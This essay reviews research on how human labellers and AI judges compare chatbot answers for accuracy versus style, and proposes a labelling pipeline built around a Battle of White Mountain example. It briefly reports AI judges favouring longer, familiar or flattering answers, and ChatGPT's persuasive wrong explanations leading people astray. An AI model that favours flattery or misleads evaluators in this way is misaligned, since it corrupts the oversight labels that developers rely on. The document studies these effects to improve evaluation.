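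Search may be more useful than this result suggests. With only 100 pairs, a two-point difference amounts to two pairs. Search should also help more with obscure subjects and recent events than with the Leaning Tower of Pisa, because a model can't recall what it never learned.

Giving GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter without the fixed sequence of steps did not improve its performance. With the detailed prompt, it also often failed to give its verdict in a usable form.

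Checking an argument piece by piece may still help with newer models. *PremiseCheck* (2026) looks for errors in peer reviews of scientific papers by checking the premises behind each comment. On 47 factual errors that two of its authors had both identified, it scored 2.7 points higher at ranking faulty comments above sound ones than GPT-5.5 did when judging each comment as a whole. The gain is modest, and the task is quite different from comparing chatbot answers.

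### The tastes of AI judges

AI judges don't lose patience, but they can have stronger style preferences than people. Findeis and colleagues list three biases from earlier research: AI judges tend to favour longer answers, the order of the answers affects their choices, and they prefer text resembling their own. In Bharadwaj's study, commercial models also chose flattering answers far more often than people did.

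In one of Findeis's experiments, the team paired correct solutions to difficult programming problems with incorrect ones written by GPT-4. Ordinary judges based on OpenAI's models chose the correct program only 26 to 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers suspect that the judges favoured the style of a related model. When the judge could run the programs, its accuracy rose to about 70 per cent.

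A developer can detect the effect of order by showing the judge each pair in both orders, and can then discard verdicts that change. This doesn't help with a preference for longer answers or familiar wording, because the judge can choose the same answer both times.

A fact-checking tool can also lead the judge to compare accuracy when another criterion should decide. The researchers read 30 general examples on which their system had used tools and still failed. It had chosen an unsuitable tool in nine of them. Some of those nine involved dangerous requests, where it checked the facts in both replies and chose the more accurate one when it should have chosen the one that refused. In 18 of the 30, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

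### Showing people evidence or a verdict

A program can assist the labeller instead of replacing them, by showing either just the relevant passages it finds or the passages with an explanation and a verdict. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, 80 crowdworkers were split into five groups. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them false, that other people had written to be hard to check.

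People who saw only the claim judged it correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for those who also saw ten Wikipedia passages and 74 per cent for those who read an explanation by ChatGPT. The explanation took one minute per claim to read, and the passages took two and a half. Splitting the results by whether ChatGPT was right removes the explanation's apparent advantage.

| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
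|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People mostly accepted the conclusion of ChatGPT's explanation. They often said the explanation looked convincing, particularly when it quoted the passages, even if its interpretation of them was wrong. Showing people the passages as well didn't reliably stop them from accepting wrong explanations. Giving them arguments for both sides made them rely less on ChatGPT, but also made it harder for them to recognise when ChatGPT was right.

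ChatGPT's verdicts were correct for 78 per cent of the claims. People who read its explanations were right slightly less often, so on these figures a developer would have done at least as well using the verdicts alone. Each group had only 16 people, and the model dates from 2023.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to find a task on which people could add something to an AI's work. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to realistic requests. Their AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched for evidence, selected quotations and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times, and they measured its confidence by the share of verdicts that matched the most common one.

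The checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual crowdworkers and 80.6 per cent for their majority votes. But on the 280 sentences for which the checker's confidence was lowest, its accuracy was only 60.5 per cent, while that of the majority votes was 71.3 per cent. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

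The researchers then tested ten kinds of help on such sentences. Explanations, verdicts and confidence scores made people rely too much on the checker. Search results and quotations worked best and brought the combined accuracy to 91.3 per cent. If people judged the same 280 sentences, their accuracy on those sentences must have risen from 71 to about 85 per cent.

People in this arrangement never see the checker's confident errors, and it was wrong on about 125 of the sentences it did not pass to them. As people became more practised, the search results and quotations stopped helping them, and help that steered them towards a verdict made them less accurate. A labelling company whose staff do this work every day may therefore gain less than the headline result suggests.

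More time for research doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to judge GPT-4's answers on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each of 48 questions, they read the answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4.

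GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions. The people with the list were right on 73 per cent and those without it on 74 per cent, so their research made them no more accurate than accepting every answer would have. They also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after the research, even when the answers were wrong.

The questions were specialised, and the researchers had worded them so that nobody could find the answer by searching for the question itself. A simple fact, such as the date of a battle, is much easier to look up. But the participants knew that GPT-4 was usually right and saw its answer before they began, which may have led them to look for evidence that supported the answer rather than contradicted it.

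In a separate study with GPT-3.5, Recchia and colleagues showed half of the 192 participants arguments for both possible answers. This didn't improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the other participants when the model was wrong. Two answers that disagree on a date have a similar advantage, since they give the labeller a reason to look for evidence on both.

Labellers' accuracy can also depend on their attitudes to AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels that an AI system had already filled in for tables of emissions data. Those who were less favourable to AI changed more labels, including some correct ones, but were more accurate overall because they left fewer mistakes in place. Participants also showed a weak tendency to leave errors unreported when correcting them meant more work.

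### Separate ratings for accuracy and style

Labellers with good evidence about accuracy also need a way to record it separately from style. In HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA's labellers scored each answer on qualities such as correctness before choosing between the two. A form like this lets a labeller mark one answer as more correct and the other as easier to read. The developer can then decide how much each quality should count, which is impossible if labellers record only an overall preference.

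Giving labellers a separate box for each rating doesn't guarantee that they judge each one separately, as Hosking's test with the wrong prompts showed. It may be safer to assign the ratings to different people. Hosking and colleagues did this for most of their ratings, and barred participants from doing more than one type of labelling.

It can also be hard to tell a factual error from a matter of opinion. For *PremiseCheck*, two of the authors sorted 178 criticisms of scientific papers into factual errors, matters of judgement and unclear cases. They disagreed about 38, and in 17 of these one saw a factual error where the other saw a matter of judgement. Likewise, in a history of the Thirty Years' War, the year of the Battle of White Mountain is a fact, but whether the battle made a longer war inevitable is open to argument.

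Practice makes labellers more consistent. The three labellers in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) decided which sentences contained a factual claim, and discussed their disagreements after each of two practice rounds. Their agreement rose from 0.44 to 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. All three were familiar with language technology, and one was an author of the paper, so crowdworkers might need more practice.

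Written reasons did little to improve NVIDIA's reward model, but they are still useful if they let someone else check the verdict. Niwa and colleagues had labellers mark the exact words that were wrong and save the web address and passage behind each decision. Two other people then judged 50 of the claims using the saved passages, and all the verdicts agreed for 94 per cent of those claims.

This shows that the passages supported the verdicts, but not that the labellers had found the best passages, because the people repeating the work didn't search for themselves. If a labeller had relied on a web page with the wrong year for the battle, the people repeating the work would probably have made the same mistake.

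### Does a checklist correct the scores?

Asking labellers about errors before asking for an overall score can change that score. Hosking and colleagues saw this effect, which they call priming, in their first experiment.

Checking for errors first seems to have corrected some of the overall scores. Labellers who gave only an overall score ranked the human-written answers third out of five sources, while those who had checked for errors ranked them last. The checkers had marked factual errors in 8.3 per cent of the human-written answers, a higher share than for any of the four models.

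Other changes don't fit this explanation. Cohere's smaller Command model had the second-highest rate of marked factual errors and the highest rate of misrepresenting the prompt, yet the checkers gave it a slightly higher average score than other labellers did. In the second experiment, the checkers scored all five models slightly higher than other labellers did and ranked them in the same order. The checklist didn't simply make people stricter, and most of these differences are too small to explain with any confidence.

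The list may also have been one-sided. It contained ten faults and no merits, because the researchers left out qualities they considered too subjective, such as ease of understanding. Someone who has just looked for ten faults may give less credit for a clear explanation than an ordinary reader would.

When a checklist changes a labeller's score, whether the change is a correction depends on why it happened. If the checklist leads the labeller to look up the Battle of White Mountain and discover that the answer gives the wrong date, the new score rests on better information. If the labeller had already noticed the error and takes off more points only because the checklist mentions factual errors, the checklist has changed the labeller's priorities. That is acceptable if the company has decided to put accuracy first, as NVIDIA did, but it introduces a new bias if the aim is to find out what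 users want.

Asking labellers to look for factual errors before they choose between two answers may help them find errors, but it may also make them give errors more weight simply because the form mentions them. Hosking's data can't separate these effects, but an experiment could. One group would look for factual errors before choosing, another would count headings, and a third would choose immediately. Reference labels would show which answer was more accurate. If counting headings made labellers give headings more weight, that would show that the form's questions affect their preferences. If the first group also found more of the errors and chose the more accurate answer more often, looking for errors would have a real benefit as well.

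### Ties and "cannot tell"

A tie is the right verdict when a labeller has checked everything in two answers and found them equal, but "cannot tell" is more honest when the labeller sees no difference because they checked nothing. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), labellers could mark a claim as true, false or unverified, and they used "unverified" when the evidence was insufficient or ambiguous.

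In the 30-claim model, labellers who go by style when they find no errors choose the more accurate answer 46 per cent of the time. If they say "cannot tell" instead, they give a verdict on only 35 per cent of pairs, but 76 per cent of those verdicts are correct.

If the training process leaves out the missing verdicts, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the more accurate answer a lead of 1.13 points. If it treats each one as a tie, with half a win for each answer, the lead shrinks to 0.36, because a lack of checking then counts as evidence that the answers are equally good.

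A "cannot tell" option works only if labellers can use it without a penalty. Jain and colleagues offered their crowdworkers "Can't confidently assess" but asked them to try to avoid it, and counted it as incorrect when measuring accuracy. That made sense for their comparison, but a company that paid people by such a measure would encourage guessing. But if "cannot tell" earns full pay, choosing it becomes the quickest way to finish the work. Before accepting that answer, a company could ask labellers to list the claims they checked.

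### Matched pairs and experts

A project can also stop style from deciding the result by making both answers equally polished. Findeis's team did this when it inserted errors into one of two similar answers from the same model. In the 30-claim model, labellers who find no error in a matched pair have no reason to favour either answer. If they choose at random, labellers overall pick the more accurate answer 59 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when style draws those who find no error to the less accurate one.

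Because each labeller is now right more than half the time, voting starts to help. A majority of five independent labellers would be right about 67 per cent of the time. Matching the answers for polish doesn't help labellers find more errors, but it replaces a consistent bias towards polished answers with random mistakes, which additional labels can correct.

Matched pairs don't show which style is better, so the project needs other labels for that. Inserting errors by hand also takes time, and the inserted errors may be easier or harder to notice than a model's own.

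Experts are well suited to labelling specialised prompts, since a historian may notice a wrong date without looking it up. But some knowledge of a subject is not always enough. Recchia and colleagues found no significant link between their freelancers' self-reported experience in medicine, law and invented languages and better final judgements. This measure of experience was not a test of expertise.

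Xu's experts had degrees in their fields, but they often chose answers for reasons that require no expertise, such as being easier to understand. Experts' time may be better spent on claims that a search hasn't settled.

### Applying the remedies to the White Mountain pair

The steps below apply these remedies together to the two answers about the Thirty Years' War. They are a proposal, and none of the studies tested the whole sequence.

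1. **Find disagreements.** A program splits both answers into claims and lists those that conflict. It finds that A dates the Battle of White Mountain to 1622 and B to 1620.
2. **Check the dates.** A labeller receives the two dates in plain sentences, without the rest of the answers, and looks up the battle. A program may supply passages from reliable sources, but no verdict. The tone and headings of answer A can't influence this step, because the labeller doesn't see them.
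3. **Record the finding.** The labeller marks 1622 as false and 1620 as true, and saves the passage and its address. A second person checks the passage. If the sources conflict, the verdict is "cannot tell" and the question goes to a historian.
4. **Check other claims.** The program searches for evidence on the claims that only one answer makes, and on a random selection of those they share. A person reviews anything it rejects.
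5. **Judge readability.** Different labellers compare the full answers after someone has changed A's date to 1620. They say which is easier to follow, and know that the facts are not in question.

The first step can reduce the work to a few minutes when the answers conflict, but it misses any error they share. If both answers wrongly dated the battle to 1621, the program would list no disagreement about the date, and only the random checks in the fourth step could reveal the mistake. Skipping those checks would be risky because two answers from the same model may often share errors.

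Correcting the date before labellers compare readability prevents a known error from lowering A's rating for clarity. This is easy when the error is a single year. If an answer got the causes of the war wrong, correcting it would mean rewriting whole paragraphs, and the labellers would no longer be judging the model's own explanation.

Suppose four of the five labellers in the last step prefer A. The project then has two results instead of one:

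| Question | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is more accurate? | B | A's date is false, with a saved source |
| Which is easier to read? | A, by four votes to one | Both versions had the same date |

A developer who needs a single score still has to choose the weights. Suppose A leads by one step on layout and B leads by one step on accuracy. With the earlier weights of 0.3 for accuracy and 0.5 for layout, A would have a 55 per cent chance of winning. Raising the weight for accuracy to 0.8 would give B a 57 per cent chance. The developer could make that change without collecting new labels. The developer could also use different weights for a student who wants an overview and one who plans to copy the dates into an essay.
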